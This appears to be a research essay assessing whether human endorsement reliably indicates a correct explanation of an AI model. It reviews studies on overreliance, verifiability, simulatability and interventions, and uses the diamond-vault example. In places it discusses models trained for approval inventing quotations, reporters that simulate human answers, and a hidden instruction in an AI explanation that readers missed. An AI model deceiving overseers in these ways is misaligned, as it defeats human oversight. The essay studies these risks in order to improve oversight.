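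The tutoring study gives another reason to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's. Tutors' agreement with GPT-4 had a likelihood ratio of 1.45 when they judged cases without seeing its answer, compared with 1.18 when they had seen it. An overseer who wants to use endorsement as evidence could therefore record people's own answers first and count those that match the AI's. This works only if people can form their own answers, which they may be unable to do when judging a translation of an unfamiliar model.

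Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. Everyone in the analysis by Spillner and colleagues answered first, and they still switched to a wrong answer 34 percent of the time when the AI contradicted a correct one. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 48 percent of the time. People who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it, perhaps because they had better reasons for it or had become attached to it.

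### General and specific warnings

Every law student in the bail experiment read the same warning about explanations, so the warning's effect is unknown. Buçinca and colleagues came closer to testing a warning. One of their simpler designs displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the design that showed only the explanation.

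Specific information may work better, as it did when Goyal and colleagues told participants about the bias in their loan model. A general warning gives people reason to doubt everything equally, whereas a specific one helps them know what to look for. But someone must find the fault before they can warn others about it. Even a general warning might help some people, given the clinicians' lack of awareness of biased models, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

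### Tutorials about one model

Someone who knows how a particular model works might need no warning about its faults. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns that one model had learned. The model judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were real or invented by paid writers, based only on which words appeared in them. It was right 86.3 percent of the time. It treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, probably because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of describing specific places.

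Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or to none. Some tutorials listed signs of fake reviews, such as more superlatives. In others, participants guessed whether each of ten example reviews was fake, then saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it. Afterward, everyone judged 20 new reviews without help.

After a tutorial, people scored about 60 percent, which was better than without one but far below the model's score. The improvement was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials. People's ratings of the tutorials were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Of those who took a tutorial, 73.8 percent found it useful. The most popular one combined rules with examples, and about 90 percent of its users called it useful, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

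In a second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and some people also saw color-coded highlights while judging new reviews. Their accuracy rose above 70 percent. Here too, they did no better than the best groups in an earlier study without tutorials, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

These tutorials gave people feedback on their own answers but no practice with the model's mistakes, because the model happened to be right about every example. The feedback in the review tasks by Bansal and colleagues revealed the AI's errors, but every group received it, so that experiment does not show what difference the feedback made. A better test would give only some people feedback on a mixture of right and wrong advice, then compare how often people with and without feedback accept right and wrong advice on new cases.

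### Learning the model's own concepts

None of these experiments taught people a model's own concepts and then tested whether they could tell true descriptions of the model from false ones. The hotel tutorials come closest, but they taught patterns made up of ordinary English words, and then tested whether people could spot fake reviews. A model with unfamiliar concepts would presumably be harder to learn from. In a third experiment, Lai and colleagues found that people performed better with tutorials and explanations from the simple word-based model than with those from BERT, a more complex model that was right 90.9 percent of the time.

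In interviews with 16 graduate students who tried the tutorials, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why the model associated certain words with fake reviews, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 relied on memorized words or simple pattern matching. People who study an unfamiliar model might likewise invent stories that make its concepts seem familiar, and then feel they understand it.

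Researchers could test this kind of training with a model whose concepts they know but the participants don't. They could teach those concepts to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone to judge a mixture of true and false descriptions of the model. If the training worked, the likelihood ratio of endorsement would be higher in the trained half. Some of the false descriptions would need to be written to convince trained readers, since a model trained for approval would learn to produce descriptions like that.

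A course on a model that nobody understands yet could be wrong. Lai and colleagues could correct their participants because they knew which reviews were fake, whatever the model predicted. A course on the predictor in the vault example would have to start from someone's translation of its concepts. If that translation was wrong, careful students would learn the error and might later reject the correct translation because it contradicted the course.

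## When human judgment does track the truth

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no easy way to check what the AI told them. Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this accounts for many of the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

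Suppose an AI says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people must solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help someone who can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80 percent of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If this person can always tell whether the AI is right, and classifies the image themselves when it is wrong, they will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time.

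Explanations that look similar can differ in how much they let readers check. Bansal and colleagues showed readers beer reviews with highlighted words indicating what had influenced the model, but readers still had to judge the review themselves. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source, however, can settle a factual question by itself.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. The only explanations that clearly helped people do better than both the AI alone and people working without it were those that let people verify the AI's answer. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results were published, so the pattern may partly reflect how they classified them.

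*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence because it varied how much effort checking took. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, where explanations saved more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without them. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

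Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument about a logic question, for example, is not much easier than thinking about the question.

Even in a maze, checking the proposed route has limits. A line through a wall proves that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, a valid route to one of them doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, and even then they would have to know that no shorter route existed.

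### Fact-checking with the documents at hand

Written evidence is harder to check than a line through a maze. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

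In early pilot sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 | 55% |
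| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 | 83% |

Overall, participants used 73.4 percent of right verdicts and 35.7 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The ratio in the used-car experiment was about 1.2. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the "do more research" option let people decline a verdict without committing to the opposite one. Still, these participants could often tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

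The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People who saw explanations were less likely to open every document, but this did not noticeably hurt their judgment, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific passages.

Because every group could open the documents, the study can't show how much the documents helped. Only three participants never opened one. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, where sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, which made checking easier.

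Participants also responded to the AI's reported certainty, which didn't help them because the researchers had balanced it across correct and incorrect verdicts. They used 62.6 percent of verdicts when the AI reported high certainty and 46.5 percent when it reported low certainty. Some also treated statistics in a document as a sign of reliability, despite not knowing where the document came from.

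### Quiz players who recognize an answer

People with enough knowledge may be able to check an answer without documents. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*. On some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4 percent. Always picking the right AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.6 percent, so the teams did better than they could have by only choosing between the AIs. They also kept 98 percent of their correct first answers. Players who can't recall a name can presumably often recognize it and see that it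 fits the clues.

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching, in which teams give up a wrong answer for a right one, by 12 percent. But they did not assign explanations at random, and they acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. For example, an AI system may cite clues more easily on questions it can answer.

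The features that best predicted whether an AI's answer was right were mostly different from those that best predicted whether a team would choose it. Coherent reasoning and signs of understanding the question were good predictors of a right answer, but the teams relied more on quotations and similar wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both.

Preferring quotations is sensible when readers can check them against the question on the screen. It could be a weakness when they can't, since the trained model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to invent quotations. Even these players were vulnerable to false confirmation. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

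The mazes, fact-checks and quizzes all tested judgments about answers, not about how the AI reached them. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an unfaithful explanation can still let people verify the answer. For example, the two-sided arguments that may have helped participants judge exam answers were not reports of DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

### Predicting what the model will do

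An accurate explanation of a model should help people predict its behavior. Researchers can therefore show someone an explanation, ask what the model will do on a new input, and compare the prediction with what the model does. This tests what the person has learned about the model, regardless of how convincing they found the explanation.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, the model answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but the model answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, yet it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

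Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation a model gave for its answer. Human annotators then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. An explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 77 to 84 percent precision.

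The test can expose at least some false explanations. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so readers would have predicted better by assuming the opposite of what these explanations implied.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks), so they were almost useless for identifying which explanations would help people predict the model. The ratings were not merely random, since different people's ratings had a correlation of about 0.38 with each other.

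The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Chen and colleagues calculated each correlation from only four explanations of the same question. Annotators could infer an answer to only about six in ten follow-up questions, so a different set of questions might have changed an explanation's precision considerably. This noise would pull the correlation toward zero.

Explanations can also increase people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The accuracy gain could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 700 predictions in each condition. Some volunteers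 abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer.

### When the predictors are AI models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from a much larger test. They asked 18 models to make and explain judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five AI models, including some of the 18, then predicted each model's judgment of a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original judgment. Most of the similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features.

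The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so explanations improved predictions for every model, but most errors remained.

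All five predictors were wrong for about 7 percent of the explanations from leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which broke its stated principle and again spared the women.

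An explanation can also help predict a model's behavior without accurately describing what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes could not have been reports of the first model's reasoning, but they were nearly as useful for prediction.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
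|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did consistently better than outsiders' explanations, which Mayne and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But in every model family, the outsider's explanations provided at least 88 percent of the benefit, so most of the gain could come from sensible guesses about how such a model would judge similar cases. Fidelity has the same weakness, since Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem shows that an explanation can match every output and still name the wrong cause.

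The tests by Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether people would benefit from explanations as much as the AI predictors did. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations improved AI judges' accuracy by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people, though the people judged only a subset of the cases. On questions with two possible answers, an AI judge's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time. Agreement was closer in the study by Chen and colleagues, where GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied roughly as often as people agreed with each other.

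AI predictors may also barely use the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how other models would classify texts. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70 percent of the time when they knew only the task and the category names. Adding explanations usually changed little. When the researchers hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", the explanations that scored best simply revealed the hidden name. Mayne and colleagues guard against the first of these problems by subtracting how well predictors do without the explanation.

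The explanations that help an AI predictor may be similar to those that helped the quiz players. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), plain templates quoting a text's most influential sentence were more useful to an AI judge than more fluent explanations.

### Changing the supposed cause

Someone with access to a model's internals can intervene as well as predict, by changing the supposed cause of an output and observing what happens. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers do this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

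Their tool divided CLIP's activations into components. For each component, it displayed a short description, example images that activated it strongly, and an estimate of how much it contributed to the current prediction. Participants first had to diagnose errors from this information alone. They then got sliders that changed the strength of each component:

new activation = old activation × (1 + *m*)

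Setting *m* to −1 turned the component off, and setting it to 1 doubled its activation. In one task, text written on an image caused the model to misidentify what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted its prediction toward a lower-status job.

Before they had the sliders, all eight participants reasoned from which components seemed to be associated with the error. Afterward, all eight tested at least one component by changing it, and six stated a hypothesis first. Two had initially expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. With the sliders, six participants based their trust on how the model responded, and one of the two who had relied on plausibility now valued being able to verify a hypothesis.

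The study shows how people's reasoning changed, but not whether they became better at rejecting false explanations, because the researchers didn't deliberately include any. Participants always used the sliders second, so practice may also have contributed to the change. The causes of the errors were easy to guess because the writing was visible on the image.

All eight participants corrected both errors, but they could do so without understanding what they were doing. One participant fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or finding the responsible component. Only one understood how the sliders changed the activations. Several warned that changing one component might affect others, or that a fix for one image might not work on the next.

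A component's description can still be wrong when an intervention succeeds. Suppose that turning off a component labeled "woman" changes a prediction from "nurse" to "doctor". This is good evidence that the component affects the prediction, but a component that responds to long hair could produce the same result if the woman in the picture has long hair. The same problem appeared in a stricter form in the toy networks studied by Méloux and colleagues, where two different algorithms passed every intervention test.

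A second intervention can sometimes distinguish between two explanations. In the vault example, suppose someone finds a part of the predictor that seems to represent the diamond being on its pedestal. When they turn it down, the predicted footage changes to an empty pedestal. The part might represent the diamond itself, or only what the camera will show. To test this, they could repeat the change in a case where a hacked camera plays a recording of the diamond. The predicted footage should stay the same if the part represents the diamond itself, but show an empty pedestal if it represents the camera's picture. However, someone has to think of this test and know that the camera has been hacked.

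## What the evidence implies for endorsement as the standard

People judged best when they had something to check, such as a line through a maze or a document on the same screen. Someone choosing among translations of a large model may have little basis for the choice beyond a sense that one is right. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of endorsement for translations, but the endorsement rates for answers allow a rough calculation.

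### One correct translation in a hundred

Suppose there are 100 candidate translations of a model and only one is correct. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read the model's reasoning accepted 75 percent of its right answers and 54 percent of its wrong ones. They were judging answers, not translations, so the rates for translations could be much better or much worse. If we use these figures anyway, the likelihood ratio is 75/54, or about 1.39.

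The odds that any one candidate is correct start at 1 to 99. After one endorsement, they are:

1/99 × 75/54 ≈ 0.014

The probability has risen from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. If twenty people endorse the same candidate, and each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the ratios multiply:

1/99 × (75/54)²⁰ ≈ 1/99 × 713 ≈ 7.2

Odds of 7.2 to 1 mean a probability of about 88 percent, so judges who are almost useless individually can be quite informative as a group.

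But this holds only if all twenty say yes, and judges like these would unanimously endorse even the correct translation only 0.3 percent of the time. The most likely result for the correct translation is 15 endorsements and five refusals. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 25/46, because these judges refuse 25 percent of correct candidates and 46 percent of wrong ones. The probability that it is correct is then only about 6 percent, and on average four or five of the wrong candidates would do at least as well. If 75 judges on a panel of 100 endorsed the candidate, the probability would be about 99 percent.

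There may also be far more than a hundred candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues counted more than 45,000 for one tiny network. If there were that many and only one was correct, an explanation that twenty judges unanimously endorsed would have a 1.6 percent probability of being correct. With 39 unanimous endorsements, the probability would rise to about 89 percent. Adding independent judges could therefore make up for a much larger set of candidates, but it is harder to make judges independent than to add more of them.

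### Judges who make the same mistakes

If twenty judges share all their errors, the other nineteen endorse whatever the first one endorses, and the probability stays at 1.4 percent. Real panels fall between this case and fully independent errors, but even a small amount of shared error removes a surprising amount of the benefit of adding judges.

Suppose the twenty usually judge independently, but there is a 1 percent chance that something leads them all to the same verdict, such as a phrase that everyone finds convincing. In that case, they all endorse a correct candidate with probability 75 percent and a wrong one with probability 54 percent. The chances of a unanimous endorsement are:

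correct candidate: 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0106

wrong candidate: 0.01 × 0.54 + 0.99 × 0.54²⁰ ≈ 0.0054

The likelihood ratio is now about 2, so twenty endorsements raise the probability from 1 percent to 2 percent instead of to 88 percent. Independent judges are so rarely unanimous that when a panel does agree unanimously, the shared influence is the more likely reason.

Readers share mistakes. When at least half of 80 graduates agreed on which sentence in a reasoning trace was influential, their shared choice was wrong more often than right. People who had all learned about a model from the same course would presumably share more errors. Separate teams that used different tools to work out translations and then compared the results would be a better safeguard than a larger panel.

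### Justifications chosen to win approval

So far, the rates have stayed fixed while the judges voted, but they would change if whoever supplied the translations wrote several justifications for each candidate and showed judges only the most convincing one.

Suppose each justification would convince a judge at the rates above, independently of the others, and the supplier can perfectly predict the judge's reaction. If the supplier has *n* justifications to choose from, the judge endorses a correct candidate with probability 1 − 0.25ⁿ and a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.46ⁿ.

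| Justifications to choose from | Endorse if correct | Endorse if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability after 20 independent endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 54% | 1.39 | 88% |
| 2 | 94% | 79% | 1.19 | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 1.02 | 1.5% |

When there are five justifications to choose from, twenty endorsements provide about as much evidence as one did before. Refusals become very informative, because judges refuse a wrong candidate 21 times as often as the correct one. But each judge refuses only about two of the 99 wrong candidates.

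Actual selection would be less efficient because justifications for the same claim tend to fail for the same reasons, and no supplier can predict a judge perfectly. Mild selection can favor true explanations, but training for approval raised the false acceptance rate in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### The feeling that a translation is right

For a single endorsement to raise the probability that a translation is correct from 1 to 90 percent, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9 × 99, or 891. People who endorsed 90 percent of correct translations could endorse only about one in a thousand wrong ones. A codebreaker can be this accurate because wrong keys produce gibberish. Christiano and colleagues hoped that translations would be similarly easy to recognize when they suggested that the true correspondence might "click into place".

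Philosophers of science disagree about whether the feeling of understanding is a sign of truth. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that it is unreliable. The philosopher Charles Peirce had compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock, and Trout replies that alchemists surely felt the key turn too. He adds that Ptolemy was confident that the Earth lay at the center of the universe, and that Copernicus wrote that the mind "shudders" at two alternatives to a central Sun. These examples show that the feeling can accompany a false theory, but not how often it does, because Trout chose them to make the point.

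A 1977 psychology study that Trout describes comes closer to giving a rate. People answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. If people were right on half the questions overall, this near-certainty would have a likelihood ratio of between about 6 and 9. That is much higher than 1.39, but it would raise a probability of 1 percent only to between 5 and 8 percent. If they were right on more than half, the ratio would be lower.

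Trout also blames hindsight. After Richard Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people tended to remember their earlier predictions as more accurate than they had been. Someone who has just read a translation may likewise feel that it was obvious all along. Researchers have found experts, including physicists, economists and demographers, overconfident even about their own subjects.

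Those studies were about facts and forecasts, but Trout sees no reason to expect explanations to be different. Experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and co-authors are more direct. People rated how well they understood familiar devices, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then tended to lower their ratings. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) takes such experiments to suggest that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things, and argues that scientists may do so too. The results are also mildly encouraging, because trying to explain the devices exposed part of the problem. A panel could require its members to write out how a translation works before they endorse it. This would reveal gaps in their understanding, but it would not reveal that a complete and coherent account was false.

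Overconfidence may also be curable. Trout mentions a study in which persistent, specially prepared feedback eliminated it, but dismisses this as no help to scientists, who never receive such feedback. People who judge translations could receive it, at least while practicing on small models that researchers already understand. It is an open question whether the improvement would carry over to a model with unfamiliar concepts.

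The click might still be reliable in people whose background beliefs are accurate. A modern chemist's sense that a mechanism fits is surely worth more than an alchemist's, and Trout thinks that judgments of accuracy are systematically correct when people have a good theory of the subject. But people need the translation to get a good theory of the model, so they can't assume they already have one. Downes (2017), in a response to Trout's later work, points out that ease of thinking strengthens the sense of understanding and can sustain completely mistaken worldviews. People who had spent years learning a wrong translation would also find it easy to think in.

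*Making sense of understanding* (De Regt, 2004) accuses Trout of denouncing understanding itself as irrelevant or even dangerous, and defends a pragmatic conception of understanding that matters to knowledge. Trout's reply, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005), calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. The two may disagree less about the feeling of understanding than this exchange suggests. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both accounts identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions, so a feeling alone would not be enough on either account.

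*Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) describes these abilities in more detail. Suppose someone in a coffee shop bumps a table with a knee and a cup spills. To understand the spill, an observer has to identify the bump as its cause, rather than the music or the color of the cup, and be able to anticipate what would have happened without it. Understanding also requires a reliable connection to the facts. Grimm denies that someone who reads animal entrails and reaches a true explanation by luck has understood what happened. Similarly, a judge who endorses the correct translation, but would have endorsed a human simulator just as readily, has provided no evidence that the translation is correct.

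Grimm rejects Linda Zagzebski's view that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Even if Zagzebski were right that people who understand a translation know that they do, people who misunderstand it might also feel that they understand it. The value of an endorsement depends heavily on how often that happens.

### When someone imitates clarity

Overconfidence and hindsight mislead people by accident, but in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen considers what happens when someone produces the feeling of understanding on purpose. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a rough signal for when to stop. Nguyen proposes that they keep going when they feel confused and treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have probably thought enough. If so, a false account that feels clear will not get the scrutiny that would have exposed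 it.

Someone imitating clarity also has an advantage over someone trying to be accurate, because the imitator can choose neat categories and satisfying connections without fitting them to the facts. The account only has to hold up until the reader stops examining it. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores such as national rankings, but nobody has to intend the deception, and training a model for approval could have the same effect.

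Nguyen doesn't think people are foolish to rely on such signals, and cites an analysis which found that fluency, the ease with which people process an idea, is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. If the same holds for translations, fluency is a poor guide when 99 candidates are wrong and only one is correct. People can also learn to distrust a signal that has misled them, but only if they find out about their mistakes. Unlike a bad theory of bridge-building, which leads to collapsed bridges, a bad translation of a model might not cause any visible trouble until someone relied on it in an unusual situation.

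Nguyen suggests that clarity ends inquiry, but presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The hypothesis loosely fits the finding that most participants missed an instruction hidden in an AI's explanation.

### Endorsement as the definition of correctness

Someone can define a correct translation as one that suitable people would endorse and still accept everything said so far about error rates. An ordinary person's mistake doesn't count against this definition, just as a color-blind person's mistake doesn't count against defining red things as those that look red to people with normal sight in daylight.

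This is a fair reply, but it depends entirely on how we describe a suitable judge. The definition of red works because we can say what daylight and normal sight are without first knowing which things are red. Similarly, a definition of correct translation needs a description of a suitable judge that we can give without first knowing which translations are correct.

If the defender defines ideal judges as people whom wrong translations never fool, the definition is circular. Such judges would certainly endorse only correct translations, but nobody could identify them without already knowing which translations were correct. Requiring judges to have "learned the model's ontology" can be circular in the same way, though it sounds more concrete, because a person who has studied the model for years and come away with the wrong concepts hasn't learned its ontology. On Grimm's account, such a person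 doesn't understand the model either, however strongly they feel that they do.

The defender can avoid the circle by describing a procedure. For example, ten researchers might study the model full time for five years, with capable AI assistants and access to every activation, and then vote. Anyone could check whether the researchers had followed this procedure without knowing which translation was correct. But people who follow the procedure might still be fooled, so evidence about the effects of study and time becomes relevant.

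That evidence is mixed. Most of the law students who read a flattering explanation of the bail model were misled despite having unlimited time, and trained tutors were stricter than other participants but not clearly more discerning. But making people think before they accepted advice seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. None of these conditions is close to five years of study, so the results are weak evidence about how the ten researchers would vote. Still, the defender can't dismiss them as irrelevant in principle.

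A fixed procedure also has counterexamples. Suppose the predictor predicts that a thief will steal the diamond and leave a fake, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and the ten researchers vote for the reporter. Under the definition, the reporter is a correct translator. But if a sixth year of study would have changed the researchers' minds, it seems more natural to say that they were wrong after five years.

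The defender could require an endorsement that no further study of the model would overturn. This removes the arbitrary deadline, but nobody could observe such an endorsement, and different teams might settle permanently on different translations. Some errors might also survive any amount of human study. The defender could reply that an error nobody could detect by studying the model isn't an error. That position is consistent, but it gives up what made a correct translation worth having, because an owner who trusted the reporter would still lose the diamond.

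### What people can settle and what they can't

A translation connects a state of the model to a human phrase, and people have more authority over the phrase than over the state. Suppose the predictor represents the diamond as a heap of dust on the pedestal. Whether that counts as the diamond still being there depends on what people mean by the words, and their considered verdict may well settle it. But their verdict does not determine whether the predictor represents dust.

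Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid borderline cases like this. In their game, a reporter's answer counts as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Defining correctness by endorsement is most plausible for borderline cases, where the meaning of a human word is in doubt, and much less plausible when the question is whether a diamond has been stolen.

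### Interpretations that make every answer true

An argument from mathematical logic shows that people can approve every answer even when the words in those answers are linked to the wrong things in the model. In this argument, the answers that a human teacher approves are a set of sentences, and a translation is a dictionary that links each word to something in the predictor. A dictionary fits if it makes all the approved sentences true. In a large predictor, many dictionaries may fit, including absurd ones. For example, a dictionary might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if the predictor happened to represent eggs whenever the teacher said that the diamond was there.

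Chance alone can produce such matches. Suppose the teacher gives ten yes-or-no answers, and the predictor has a million units that are each on or off at random. On average, one unit in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will match all ten answers, so about 977 units could be mistaken for one that represents "the diamond is there". With 30 answers, even one accidental match would be unlikely.

Collecting more of the teacher's answers doesn't rule out a unit that tracks what the teacher sees on camera, because, like a human simulator, it matches even the teacher's mistakes. A reporter could even build its dictionary to fit the teacher's answers, by predicting them and then searching the predictor for an interpretation that makes them true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. It does not guarantee that anyone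 could find one in a particular predictor, but a large predictor gives the reporter a lot to search.

If endorsing the answers were enough to make a translation correct, all these dictionaries would be correct, even though they would give different answers in cases the teacher never considered. The argument does not rule out endorsement by people who have examined the model's workings, since they might notice that the unit labeled "diamond" also responds to omelets, or that it changes when someone tampers with the camera. Judges therefore need to check how the words connect to the model as well as whether the answers sound right. A reporter could learn this skill by imitating interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, but it would also copy any mistakes they share.

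### Untested judges and rival tests

The best objection to a pessimistic reading of the experiments is that no participant had mastered a model's own concepts. People who had learned how a model represents the world might judge explanations of its reasoning as reliably as codebreakers judge their solutions, and no existing result rules this out.

But no existing result supports it either, and an overseer needs to know the error rate before relying on a verdict. Suppose trained judges examined 100 false translations planted by researchers and endorsed none of them. The false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. If the judges also endorsed 90 percent of correct translations, the likelihood ratio would be at least 30. One endorsement would then raise the probability that a translation is correct from 1 percent to at least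 23 percent, a large improvement on 1.4 percent. To demonstrate a false acceptance rate below one in a thousand, judges would have to examine about 3,000 false translations without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for false translations as convincing as the planted ones.

Defenders of endorsement can also point out that every rival test depends on human judgment, so people who distrust endorsement still have to endorse some method. Researchers who change part of a model and watch what happens have to choose the change and interpret the result. If they test whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior, they have to decide which predictions matter.

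That is true, but some judgments are much easier than others. Seeing whether the predicted footage shows an empty pedestal is easier than judging a translation of the whole predictor, and the footage can contradict what the viewer hoped to see. Trout quotes the physicist Jean Perrin, who was struck that very different ways of measuring molecular quantities gave matching numbers. Perrin felt strong conviction, but it rested on measurements that could have disagreed. Researchers can also test a method on models whose workings they know and count how often it goes wrong.

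Several incompatible explanations can pass tests other than human endorsement, as happened when interventions were used to test explanations of toy networks. Human judgment might help to choose among them if the judges' errors differ from the tests' errors. If all the remaining explanations fit everything people can observe, the judges may have to choose by which one feels right.
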